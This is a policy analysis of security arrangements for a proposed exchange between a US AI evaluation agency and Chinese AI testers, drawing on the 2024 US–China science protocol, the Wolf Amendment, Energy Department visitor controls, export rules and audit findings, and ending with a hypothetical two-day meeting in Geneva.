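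AI testers also need shared definitions. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so a proposal for talks on AI *anquan* could mean preventing accidents, stopping hackers or protecting the state. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as an "attempt" or a "successful" attack before comparing scores. Drafters could define capability elicitation without saying which prompts work, but they would need to check their examples carefully, because a worked example of a biology test could reveal more than the definition itself.

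## Excluding fields or narrowing agreements: US science policy toward China compared

The nuclear laboratory program ended in a scandal, so neither government ever decided which contacts were worth keeping. Elsewhere, US officials have made that decision in two main ways. A scoped renewal continues an agreement but narrows its subjects and adds safeguards, as the State Department did with the main US–China science agreement in 2024. A categorical exclusion bars all official contact with a country in a field or by an agency, subject at most to case-by-case waivers. Congress has applied one to NASA since 2011. Congress and some agencies have also kept people out of government laboratories because of their citizenship.

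The government treated different kinds of contact differently, so these policies can be compared as natural experiments. The comparison is rough because the cases differed from the start. Congress did not pick NASA at random, since better rocket technology can also produce better missiles.

### The 1979 agreement

President Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries opened diplomatic relations. It sets general terms under which agencies write their own protocols, and it does not oblige anyone to start a project. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) counts about 30 agency protocols and 40 sub-agreements. Their subjects include standards and metrology (the science of measurement), the specialty of CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

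Supporters and critics of scientific cooperation with China can both cite health research. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the cooperation with a long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and with flu surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine. But China has reportedly withheld flu strains that American vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan, according to the Congressional Research Service.

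The most specific estimate of American losses comes from US patent officials, who in 2017 identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under the agreement that China had commercialised without any commercial benefit to the United States. That is about ten a year since 1979, and it measures an unequal share of the profits, not leaked secrets. Chinese law may explain some of this imbalance. China IPR (2025), a blog on Chinese intellectual property law, notes that until 2019 a regulation gave the Chinese side ownership of improvements made in China, although the agreement called for sharing.

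Evidence of military losses is thinner. Congress used to require regular reports on how the agreement benefited China's economy and armed forces. In one from the mid-2000s, the State Department found no direct evidence that the agreement had contributed to the Chinese advances it assessed. The Biden administration later claimed that no dual-use technology had leaked through the agreement. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Colleagues Demand Admin Show Congress the Data on Tech Transfer* (2024), Republican members rejected that claim and asked the Commerce Department for a list of government-funded patents with Chinese inventors, including any military ties. They asked for the right data, but no answer seems to be public.

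Republicans had already offered some examples in June 2023, four months after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon. Ten House members wrote that the government had worked with China's weather agency on "instrumented balloons", and that the Agriculture Department had more than a dozen joint projects with possible military uses (Malay Mail, 2023). One involved analysing satellite and drone images to manage irrigation. The letter showed that the subjects had military uses, but it is much harder to show that China learned anything from these projects that it could not have found in published work on weather balloons and crop images.

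### The terms of the 2024 protocol

The agreement was due to expire on 27 August 2023. The two governments extended it twice, for six months each time, while they negotiated. It lapsed in August 2024, and on 13 December they signed a protocol that revived it retroactively for five years, until August 2029.

Under the new terms, as CSIS and VOA's *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation* describe them:

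- The agreement covers only basic research, in fields such as weather, oceanography and geology, and excludes "critical or emerging technologies".
- It covers only work between the two governments. The earlier text had also encouraged cooperation between universities and in the social sciences.
- Each government must use its "best efforts" to let the other's researchers and equipment enter and leave promptly. Neither should arbitrarily detain or threaten researchers, or bar them from leaving the country.
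- A new annex requires transparency and reciprocity in sharing government data.
- The State Department reviews each proposed project, followed by other agencies in a process led by the White House.
- Either side can invoke a dispute procedure, and can cancel projects if the other acts in bad faith.

The protocol uses "shall" for the promise of prompt entry and exit but "should" for the promise not to detain people. "Should" usually signals a weaker commitment in international agreements, though CSIS called the detention clause blunt. The clause also protects people only while they work on projects under the agreement. In July 2025 the State Department confirmed that China was preventing an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office, which like CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, from leaving the country. He had gone there on a private trip, so the clause would not have covered him.

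The translation may have created a loophole. China IPR notes that the English text makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", while the Chinese text uses a word for lower-level rules that do not bind Chinese courts. A ministry might therefore weaken protections for American inventors without changing a law. Testers drafting a joint protocol would need bilingual lawyers as well as a glossary.

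State Department officials argued that the new limits reduced the risks and kept the benefits, such as tsunami warnings and data on influenza and crop pests. One official said that Washington still had "significant concerns" about China's national science strategies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Roger Pielke of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supported renewal because he thought having an agreement mattered much more than its exact terms, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

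House Republicans objected to the timing as well as the content. The day before the signing, Moolenaar, Barr and colleagues (2024) wrote that a renewal in President Biden's last weeks would constrain his successor. The House had passed a bill that would have required 15 days' notice to Congress, protections for human rights and limits on research with military uses, but it never became law. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch, Colleagues Demand U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Be Revoked*, five Republican senators said renewal gave "top cover" to universities and businesses that wanted to keep working with China.

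The senators' point would also apply to a meeting between AI evaluators. Even if CAISI's testers revealed nothing, a company might decide that its own staff could now speak more freely to Chinese laboratories. The 2024 protocol partly addresses this by no longer endorsing private cooperation, and a CAISI exchange could include a similar statement.

### Little visible work since then

Marco Rubio, who had called the agreement a "horrible idea" as a senator, became secretary of state in January 2025. His department published the agreement's text that spring and does not seem to have tried to withdraw. But China IPR relayed press reports that the department planned to close the office responsible for science agreements, and CSIS described cooperation between the two governments as highly constrained.

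ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), an article from a Chinese state news service, presented the agreement as still active but narrower. Its examples were student visits, a seminar on science teaching and academic forums, not joint projects between government agencies. The Chinese side's list of results from Xi's September visit, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also omitted the agreement, though it included two giant pandas. Routine sharing of flu data would probably not make such a list, so some work may continue unnoticed.

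This makes the protocol a poor test of whether renewing a narrowed agreement is safe, because little can leak when few people meet. An agreement with narrow subjects, several layers of review and an unenthusiastic department in charge can have nearly the same effect as excluding the field.

### AI testing is probably outside the agreement

The protocol excludes technologies related to AI and quantum computing, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. AI also remains on the White House's 2026 list of critical and emerging technologies, according to Mondaq's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*.

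A lawyer could still argue that the agreement covers AI testing. The State Department said the agreement does not facilitate the *development* of such technologies, and a tester measures a model without developing it. Measurement is also one of the agreement's traditional subjects. But capability elicitation often makes a model more useful as well as easier to measure, and comparing test methods is applied work, not basic research. Unlike the protocol, Reagan's 1985 directive on open science left unclassified fundamental research unrestricted whatever its subject.

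The two governments do not seem to have tried to use the agreement for AI. Xinhua lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel as a new arrangement. An exchange between evaluators would therefore not inherit the agreement's rules on detention, data, project review or cancellation, and the negotiators would have to write their own. Because there is no earlier AI agreement to narrow, scoped renewal can only be a model for a first one.

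### The Wolf Amendment

Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, added a ban on cooperation with China to a spending law in April 2011. Congress has repeated it in NASA's funding laws since, most recently in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*. The current text, quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), stops NASA from using its funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company.

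NASA can proceed if Congress passes a law allowing the activity. Otherwise, it must consult the FBI and then certify to Congress, at least 30 days in advance, that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology or information that matters to national or economic security. It must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights abuses.

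"No risk" is much stricter than the standard for the 2024 protocol, under which a project should benefit the United States and minimise the risks. In the earlier sum, an agenda item gained the United States 15 points and lost it 10. Reviewers could approve that item under the protocol's standard, but under the Wolf standard they would have to refuse it, however large the gain, because the loss was not zero.

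A categorical rule's strictness can be an advantage if reviewers tend to underestimate what the other side learns. Suppose an exchange would bring the United States a gain of 15 points, and reviewers estimate the loss at 10 points when it is really 20. If they judged the exchange on its merits, they would approve it and leave the United States 5 points worse off. A categorical rule avoids this mistake but also refuses worthwhile exchanges, so the better rule depends on how good the reviewers are.

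The ban was hard to apply from the start. The 2011 version also covered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose staff met Chinese officials in Washington that May. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Justice Department lawyers argued that Congress could not stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy. A similar ban on CAISI might raise the same dispute, though a Treasury official would have a better claim to be conducting diplomacy than a tester comparing token budgets.

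In autumn 2013, managers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California barred Chinese nationals from a conference there on planets beyond the solar system, citing the Wolf Amendment. Several American astronomers said they would boycott the meeting. Wolf wrote to NASA that the managers had misread his amendment, which restricted bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and Chinese-owned companies, not individuals at a multinational conference. NASA blamed the managers for acting without consulting headquarters and let the Chinese scientists apply again.

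Universities still read the ban broadly. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration*, reported that NASA had warned some researchers that papers written with colleagues in China might break the rule and expose them to a lawsuit. Northwestern University was advising NASA-funded staff that nobody with links to a Chinese institution could take part in NASA-funded work, whatever their nationality. NASA said it had not changed its interpretation. Fear of lawsuits probably leads researchers to avoid contact that the law allows.

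However, some researchers seem to have ignored the ban. A House Select Committee report found "hundreds of co-authored publications" that it considered evidence of bilateral research, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Stop letting China exploit NASA research*. Grassley and Moolenaar questioned NASA about a paper that had only Stanford and Chinese authors and acknowledged NASA funding. Co-authorship doesn't prove that NASA paid for the joint part of the work, but the committee's count suggests that the ban's effect on contact was uneven.

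### What the ban did to China's space program

China landed a probe on the Moon in 2013 and another on the far side in 2019. It put a rover on Mars in 2021, finished a crewed space station in 2022 and brought rock back from the far side of the Moon in 2024. The ban did not stop China's space program but might have slowed it, and nobody knows how fast the program would have moved with NASA's help.

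China probably lost little help through the 2011 restrictions on NASA. NASA had done little with China's space agency before then, and American export rules had kept US satellites and parts off Chinese rockets since about 1999. China also found other partners, and its 2024 mission to the far side of the Moon carried instruments from France, Italy and the European Space Agency. One of the Corson panel's criteria for restricting research was that no other country would supply it freely, and European involvement suggests that much of space science does not meet that criterion.

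The ban does not seem to have ended theft either. NASA's inspector general reported that in November 2011, seven months after the ban became law, intruders using Chinese internet addresses gained full control of important systems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 2024 prosecutors charged Song Wu, an engineer at a Chinese state aerospace company, with posing by email as American researchers and engineers to ask for restricted software. NASA staff were among his alleged targets, and he has not stood trial. Neither hacking nor impersonation depends on official cooperation, so banning cooperation could not have prevented them.

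The ban reduced US access to Chinese results. When China offered rock from its 2020 Moon mission to foreign scientists, NASA certified to Congress that researchers it funded could apply. In April 2025, China agreed to lend samples to Brown University, Stony Brook University, and institutions in five other countries. The certification covered only the 2020 samples, so NASA-funded scientists need a new one to work on rocks from the Moon's far side, which only China has. NASA had also used the procedure in 2019, when one of its lunar orbiters looked for dust thrown up by a Chinese landing.

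Nobody seems to have published a full count of these certifications. In early 2026, Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Moolenaar asked the FBI for the number and outcomes of requests since fiscal year 2015, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress investigates NASA over funding ‘bilateral collaboration’ with CCP*. A very small number of certifications could mean that reviewers refused most requests or that scientists rarely made them.

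### Keeping people out

Nationality rules exclude people regardless of their field. Since 15 April 2025, a federal law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and of the plants that make weapons parts. The energy secretary can admit someone by certifying to Congress that the visit serves national security and will reveal nothing classified. The law does not cover the Energy Department's other laboratories, where most Chinese researchers in the laboratory system work.

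NASA went further that September and cut off Chinese citizens with US visas from its buildings and networks, including people who had worked there for years. The Wolf Amendment did not require this, since Wolf had said in 2013 that it did not apply to individuals.

NIST's attempt is the most relevant to CAISI. Early in 2026, managers told staff that foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers could stay for at most three years and could fill a post only if no American applicant was available, and that the acting director would approve each agreement himself. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a local news site in Colorado, first reported this. Managers planned to review people from "high-risk" countries, including China, by 31 March, and those from close allies such as Britain and Canada last, by the end of the year.

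The limits would have affected many researchers who were not Chinese. An official estimated that about 500 of NIST's nearly 6,000 scientists, staff and associates were foreign guests, and at least half of them were students or postdocs. A science doctorate takes five to seven years, so a Canadian student, for example, would have had to leave before finishing. *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (Physics Today, 2026) reported that some group leaders expected to lose eight or more people. One researcher feared that colleagues would strip an experiment for parts once the foreign scientist who built it left.

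NIST put nothing in writing at first. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) called the announcement "cloaked in secrecy" and asked for an explanation by 25 February, but did not get one. On 6 March the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, wrote to staff that there was no explicit ban on researchers from any country and no fixed time limit. But Boulder Reporting Lab found that NIST had not restored the contracts it had shortened, and that some foreign scientists were leaving. One quantum company decided to move its work elsewhere. Burkhardt also wrote that NIST was still reviewing its security rules, and no final version seems to be public.

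NIST said the changes were meant to minimise "risk to the nation" but cited no leak. As the Corson panel found, long stays carry more risk than short visits, so it is reasonable to examine them more closely. The NIST limits concerned people working in its laboratories for months or years, and would not obviously apply to Chinese delegates attending a two-day meeting. If the limits did apply, the meeting could be held in Geneva.

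The National Science Foundation is restricting collaboration by organisation rather than by field or nationality. From fiscal year 2027 it plans to forbid grantees to use its money for research with organisations on several US government lists, or with their employees, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). If CAISI adopted the same rule, it could not work with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, because the academy is on the Entity List, but it could apparently still meet the other main members of CnAISDA. In May the White House budget office proposed a wider rule covering whole "countries of concern", according to Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*.

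### Comparing the results

| | 2024 protocol | Wolf Amendment | Weapons-laboratory ban | NIST limits, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | Unknown, with little contact to judge | No sign that theft fell | Unknown | No known leak behind them |
| Knowledge gained | Possible access to Chinese health, weather and ocean data | Only through certifications | Only through waivers | None |
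| Cost to US research | Universities lose official backing | Lost access to samples, and scientists avoiding legal contact | A smaller pool of visitors and staff | Departures and unfinished experiments |
| Reversal | Ends in 2029 unless both governments renew | Ends if Congress leaves it out of a funding law | Needs a new law | Managers retreated within weeks |

Some policies are easier to reverse on paper than in practice. The Wolf Amendment expires every year, but legislators start from the previous year's text, and removing a clause about China takes more effort than leaving it in. NIST's managers dropped their limits quickly, but not all of the students who had found other laboratories came back. The 2024 protocol, by contrast, will lapse by default if either government loses interest.

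The causal evidence is weak for every option. The science agreement lapsed for 108 days in 2024, but the lapse is a poor test of the agreement's value because many projects run under their own sub-agreements and a lost collaboration would take years to show up in published papers. Nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Theft is even harder to study. Suppose investigators find ten thefts from NASA in a typical year, and a ban stops the one that comes through joint projects. Because the number of thefts varies by chance from year to year, analysts would need about 150 years of records before the ban and 150 years after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They have 15 years, during which the number of hackers, the skill of investigators and the value of NASA's research have also changed.

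Other agencies are also an imperfect comparison group. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department kept working with China after 2011, but virologists and rocket engineers have different things to lose, and NIH began investigating its own grantees in 2018. If the House committee is right about the joint papers, NASA's ban was not fully obeyed, so any difference between agencies would understate the effect of a ban that was.

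The harm exclusion does to American research is easier to see than its benefits, which gives critics a partly undeserved advantage. Reporters can interview a student who leaves NIST, but not a recruiter who was kept out. The best estimate of the harm comes from the study of life scientists with Chinese co-authors, which measured the effects of investigations and political tension in general, not of a ban on official contact.

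For CAISI, the options differ in practice mainly in what happens when reviewers are unsure. A rule like the 2024 protocol's would let them cut the sensitive item from an agenda and approve the rest. A rule like the Wolf Amendment's would require CAISI to send Congress the purpose, agenda, main participants, place and date a month ahead, and to promise that nothing of value could leak. No honest official could promise that about a discussion of capability elicitation, although one might for a bilingual glossary. The Wolf Amendment does not cover multilateral meetings, so a ban modelled on it would still let CAISI's testers meet Chinese counterparts at an international workshop, where they could talk informally without the controls of an official exchange.

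## Security rules for meetings with rival-state scientists, and what audits found

The Energy Department probably has the most detailed US rules for receiving scientists from rival countries, because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and also work with thousands of foreign researchers. Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short-term visits to those laboratories in fiscal year 2025, according to a letter of complaint published by the Office of Senator Lee (2026).

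The Department of Energy's current rules are in its *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, an order dated 31 March 2026. They do not bind CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. They also exempt unclassified events outside the United States, so they would not cover an unclassified meeting in Geneva even if Energy Department scientists attended. CAISI could still copy them, and auditors have been checking since the 1980s how well the Energy Department's laboratories follow earlier versions.

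### Approving the topics and the people

A host inviting a foreign scientist must list the information the visitor will see, name the department programme the visit helps, and say whether any of the material is a "sensitive subject". That term covers unclassified material such as export-controlled technology, details of weaknesses in computer systems, and research areas restricted in the department's Science and Technology Risk Matrix. Jay Tilden, the department's counterintelligence director, told Congress that the matrix covers AI (*Testimony of Jay Tilden*, 2025). If a Chinese scientist's request falls in a restricted area, the department must write down how the visit would benefit the United States, and an under secretary or a designated official decides whether to approve it.

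Chinese visitors fill in a questionnaire. They must account for the past ten years of work without a gap and list their publications, co-authors, patents and funders. They also say whether they have ever served in a Chinese military, intelligence or security body, whether they have taken Chinese government money in the past seven years, and whether close relatives work for the government. Almost everyone at a Chinese state institute would answer yes about government money, so the answers about military service and co-authors are probably more useful.

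The department then runs an "indices check", asking agencies such as the FBI whether they hold information about the person. For a Chinese visitor, the check must be complete before the visit starts, and the order recommends requesting it at least 45 days ahead.

An indices check finds only what an agency has already recorded. Suppose two of twelve Chinese delegates work for an intelligence service, and US agencies have records on 40% of the people who do. The checks would miss both 36% of the time. A delegate with a clean result would still have about an 11% chance of working for an intelligence service, down from 17% before the check.

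Counterintelligence officers advise under the order but have no veto. If the head of a local office disagrees with them, a senior official at headquarters decides, and an under secretary settles any remaining dispute. The department's leaders can also suspend the advance reviews when foreign officials visit headquarters for up to a day to meet them, so testers who joined such a delegation might not be checked beforehand.

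A separate Department of Energy order, 486.1A, restricts the ties that the department's own staff and contractors may have with certain foreign governments, including membership of talent programs. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) found that compliance was inconsistent and that the body the department set up to oversee these ties had not followed the order either.

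CAISI would do better to choose delegates by what they know than by where they were born. Someone who has worked on classified tests, or who holds a developer's confidential advice, could reveal more in conversation than a colleague who has worked only on public benchmarks. Choosing by birthplace would also exclude the delegation's best Chinese speakers. The Government Accountability Office's *Research Security* (2026) reported that none of the agencies it reviewed had assessed whether their research-security processes might discriminate.

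### When talking counts as exporting

American export rules cover speech. A DOE Office of Inspector General inspection report explained that if someone in the United States releases technology covered by the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations to a foreign national, the release is "deemed to be an export" to that person's home country. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Telling a Chinese visitor such information in Geneva also counts as sending it to China.

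The regulations do not cover published information, regardless of who receives it. Information counts as published if the public can get it and share it freely, for example from an open website or a conference anyone may attend. A CAISI tester can therefore go through a public elicitation guide line by line with anyone. The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research.

The exemption covers what the guide says, but it may not cover her own unpublished comments on it. If she adds that one tip works only after a change to the tool settings, she may have released unpublished technology. She would usually still need no licence, because the Commerce Department's control list does not seem to cover most know-how about testing chatbots, and technology that is not on the list can generally go to China without one. However, the list does cover technology for developing "intrusion software",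 which defeats a computer's defences, and technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins. Parts of a hacking scaffold or a biology rubric used in dangerous-capability tests might therefore be covered.

The rules are stricter when a participant works for an organisation on the Entity List. Americans need a licence to release anything the regulations cover to most listed organisations, including technology that could otherwise go to China without one. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is listed, so an unpublished remark that would be legal in front of a Tsinghua professor could require a licence if one of the academy's scientists were also present. Published material could still be discussed without a licence.

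Export rules are looser for standards work. American companies had held back in international standards bodies because listed Chinese firms such as Huawei also took part. In 2022 the Commerce Department let Americans share many less sensitive kinds of technology with listed organisations when developing a standard, and it widened the rule in 2024. The rule is meant for standards participants intend to publish. A public format for reporting test results might qualify, but a confidential protocol between two governments probably would not. Government agencies also have some exemptions of their own, so CAISI would want a written legal opinion before sending anyone.

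Export law, like trade-secret law, would usually not cover a remark about which kind of attack an agency fears most or which colleague wants to leave.

### Briefing, travel and contact

Energy Department counterintelligence officers brief the hosts and escorts of foreign visitors before a visit and debrief them afterwards. A good briefing for testers would include practice, since they can more easily resist correcting a visitor's deliberate mistake after seeing the trick once.

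Every venue has drawbacks. In China, the hosts would control the hotel, the interpreters and the network. The travel rules of the nuclear laboratory program, such as having the Americans book their own hotels, would reduce these risks. In the United States, visitors could meet far more Americans, and the nuclear weapons laboratories would normally be off limits. A third country is more neutral, although its own intelligence service may also be interested.

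The FBI advises travellers to leave unnecessary devices at home and to assume that hotel rooms and networks are not private. The usual precaution is a "clean" laptop, a borrowed machine that holds only the files approved for the trip and cannot connect to the office. Technicians inspect or wipe it when it comes back. These measures protect against theft but don't stop travellers from disclosing information in conversation.

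At an American site, escorts accompany visitors wherever the site's security plan requires. The order also requires the host to understand the visitor's work well enough to follow what the visitor is doing. An escort who knows nothing about AI could stand next to a tester and not notice her giving away a prompt. Older Department of Energy advice for hosts also recommends checking outgoing mail and watching how visitors use computers.

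Under a two-person rule, nobody meets the other delegation alone, including at meals. A colleague in the room would have made the hotel-room approaches to Peter Lee and Wen Ho Lee much harder. The rule also protects the traveller, because she has a witness if somebody later accuses her of saying too much.

Travellers should write their notes the same day, and separately so that one person's memory does not shape everyone else's. Debriefers then want to know what the visitors asked, whom they asked, and which questions they repeated. The Energy Department requires its staff to record the final status of each visit within 15 days of its end. Anyone with a US security clearance must report contact with a suspected intelligence officer, and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection or personal obligation. An ordinary professional email from a Chinese scientist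 might fall under neither rule, so CAISI would have to ask its delegates to report such emails too.

### How the rules performed

Auditors have found that the weapons laboratories often did not follow their own rules. GAO's *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988) reviewed 181 visitors from communist countries between January 1986 and September 1987, of whom 176 needed a background check. The Energy Department never obtained one for 119 of them, and for another 51 the results arrived during or after the visit. At most six of the 176, about 3%, had a completed check when they arrived. The laboratories admitted three suspected foreign agents.

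The other controls were little better. The department had identified only one of 818 visits from communist and other sensitive countries as involving a sensitive subject. GAO found at least 37 more. Officials had written 89 of the 248 required security plans and filed only about a quarter of the required reports after visits. The department had a secret watch list of foreign organisations suspected of nuclear weapons work. About 10% of the 637 visitors from other sensitive countries had links to organisations on it, but nobody had requested checks on those visitors.

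GAO repeated the exercise for 1994 to 1996. In the meantime, the department had let Los Alamos and Sandia skip most checks because of backlogs and paperwork costs. Livermore had not asked for that exception. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) shows the difference, and Government Executive (1997) gives the total for Chinese visitors:

| Laboratory | Visitors from sensitive countries | Share checked | Share of Chinese visitors checked |
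|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 2,714 | 5% | 2% |
| Sandia | 1,156 | 5% | 1% |
| Livermore | 1,602 | 44% | 39% |
| All three | 5,472 | 16% | 14% |

GAO found 13 people with suspected intelligence connections who had entered without a check, eight at Los Alamos and five at Sandia. It could not show that any of them had compromised American security. The true number of such visitors was probably higher, because the CIA refused to let GAO see its records. About 4% of the checks the department did obtain turned up unfavourable information. If the same share applied to the 4,580 unchecked visitors, about 180 would have had such information on file. That is a rough upper estimate, since the laboratories mostly checked people on riskier visits.

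Officials rarely refused a visit, even when a check returned an unfavourable result. They usually let it go ahead with stricter escorts, access to fewer buildings or a narrower subject. Laboratories that skipped the checks therefore missed warnings about which visitors to watch.

The nuclear laboratory program was running in the same years, and its organisers described background checks on visitors as one of their controls. GAO's totals cover all Chinese visitors to the laboratories and do not separate the delegations from China's weapons institutes, so they do not show whether those delegations were checked as the organisers described.

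More staff would not have fixed the failures over sensitive subjects, because laboratories relied on the host to say whether a subject was sensitive, and the offices that processed the forms lacked the technical knowledge to disagree. In one case, Russians worked with Los Alamos scientists on detecting secret nuclear tests, which was on the department's list of sensitive subjects, without the required review. Auditors also learned that one laboratory had sent a newsletter containing classified information to 11 foreign nationals, and that another had left boxes marked "sensitive materials" in a hallway that visitors used.

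In 1996 Livermore began sending every visit request from a sensitive country to a specialist who knew nuclear weapons, and Sandia began sending all its requests to an export-control official. But GAO concluded in *DOE Needs To Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors To Its Weapons Laboratories* (1998) that the problems of 1988 essentially persisted.

After the Cox report, Congress passed a law in October 1999 that required a completed check before anyone from a sensitive country could enter the weapons laboratories, apart from their public areas (Department of Energy order, 2010). A Department of Energy memo of March 2010 dropped the advance check for many visitors from sensitive countries who would see nothing sensitive, except at some sites, to cut "unnecessary administrative burdens". The 2026 order again requires completed checks for all Chinese visitors. Officials relaxed the checks in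 both 1994 and 2010 to reduce paperwork, and they would face the same pressure if meetings with Chinese evaluators became routine.

Later inspections concerned smaller failures. The DOE Office of Inspector General revisited the subject in *The Department's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2008). At one laboratory, 14 of the 27 foreign nationals whom the auditors selected no longer needed site access because their work had ended, Lobsenz reported in the trade publication Defense Daily. The office's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026), which covers the vetting of grant applicants, found enough staff and authority but gaps in the paperwork.

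All of these audits measured whether officials followed the rules. They provide very little evidence about how much information visitors took away, or would have taken if everyone had complied.

A meeting with a dozen Chinese evaluators would be small enough for CAISI to check every name. But CAISI's testers would still be judging the sensitivity of their own work, since they would write the agenda and also know best which items were sensitive. The reviewer should therefore be someone outside the team with enough technical knowledge to say no, as Livermore's reviewer was.

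### Which objection each control answers

| Control | Objection it mainly answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving topics | Threat priorities, capability elicitation | The visitors can see which subjects the Americans cut |
| Vetting visitors | State direction, talent spotting | Ties that no US agency has recorded |
| Choosing the American delegation | Threat priorities, talent spotting | The visitors still meet whoever goes |
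| Export-control review | Capability elicitation | Tips that are legal to share |
| Briefing | Threat priorities, capability elicitation | A tired tester who likes to be accurate |
| Escorts and the two-person rule | Talent spotting | Impressions formed in a group |
| Clean devices | None of the four, since they stop theft | Anything people say |
| Debriefing and contact reports | Talent spotting | People who forget, lie or leave the agency |

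These controls address the objection about state direction least well. The Americans can learn through vetting who a delegate works for, but nothing in the table stops Beijing from choosing its delegates or questioning them when they get home. At best, the Americans can limit what the delegates learn.

No rule can prevent the other side from inferring something from the questions a delegation refuses to answer. Refusing some harmless questions too would make refusals less revealing, but a delegation that refused most questions would have little reason to travel.

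Recruitment may come years after a meeting, so even a careful debriefing may not detect it. A recruiter could meet a junior tester in 2027 and have a pleasant conversation about statistics, which is all the debriefing would record. The recruiter could then send her friendly notes about her papers and offer her paid consulting in 2031, when she works for a company and no longer has anyone to report the contact to.

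### An example: two days in Geneva

Suppose CAISI agrees to meet Chinese evaluators in Geneva for two days to discuss how to report test results. They aim to produce a one-page form on which any tester could record the model's version, the number of tasks, the attempts allowed, the scoring rule, the token budget and the margin of error.

Ten weeks before the meeting, CAISI writes down what it hopes to learn and which subjects are off limits. A reviewer outside the team checks the agenda. She approves the form for reporting test results but removes a session in which each side would illustrate it with a recent hacking test. The team instead uses an invented railway chatbot whose score depends on how many attempts are counted. This example shows why the form needs a line for the scoring rule, and it does not reveal what US officials fear.

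Eight weeks before the meeting, the two sides exchange delegates' names. One of the Chinese delegates works for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. CAISI's lawyers advise that he can attend if the Americans keep to published material, or if the Commerce Department confirms in writing that the form counts as standards work. CAISI asks for the confirmation and prepares to keep to published material if it doesn't come. It also leaves two of its own testers at home, one who helps with classified cyber tests and one who wrote questions for a private biology test. This makes the delegation less expert, which is acceptable for a meeting about forms but would be a serious drawback in one about elicitation.

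A week before the meeting, the Chinese side replaces one delegate with someone nobody has had time to check. CAISI could refuse him, but it might then lose the meeting. It accepts him for the sessions on the public form and postpones a discussion of its own reporting practice. It would do the same for any late replacement, so the decision does not single him out.

The Americans rehearse on the same day. They agree on one sentence to use when an off-limits subject comes up ("We're here to talk about the form"), and they also use it to answer several harmless questions. They fly with clean laptops and stay in a hotel they booked themselves.

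On the first evening, a Chinese professor invites one tester to breakfast. She accepts and brings a colleague. He asks how many attempts CAISI allows in its biology tests, and she gives the agreed answer. Both Americans write down the question before the morning session. A single question like this is normal curiosity, so the delegation carries on.

On the second afternoon, the professor suggests filling in the form with each side's real results for a downloadable model on hacking tasks. The suggestion is reasonable, and the talks may eventually need to include a joint test of this kind. But the discussion should stop there for now, because real scores would show how much each team can get out of the model, and the first gap between them would prompt a question about methods. The American team leader says that her approval covers only the form, notes the proposal for the next agenda and closes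 the item. If she improvised, she would be deciding alone that a subject was safe, which is what the auditors criticised hosts for doing.

CAISI has also agreed in advance that the leader would end the whole meeting if anyone offered a delegate money or a job, kept pressing for a private meeting after a refusal, or tampered with a laptop. If an American disclosed something on the closed list, the leader would call a break, drop that item and telephone CAISI's security office before deciding whether to continue.

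Back in Washington, counterintelligence officers debrief each traveller separately. CAISI compares the results with the list it wrote ten weeks earlier. The two sides publish the form, so testers everywhere can use it and nobody needs a licence to discuss it.

Four months later, the professor invites the same tester to give a paid lecture in Shanghai. She reports the email, and CAISI replies on her behalf, declining the fee and sending a link to the form. If she moves to a private company the following year, the next invitation will go to her personal address. CAISI can ask her to keep reporting such approaches but would be relying on her goodwill.
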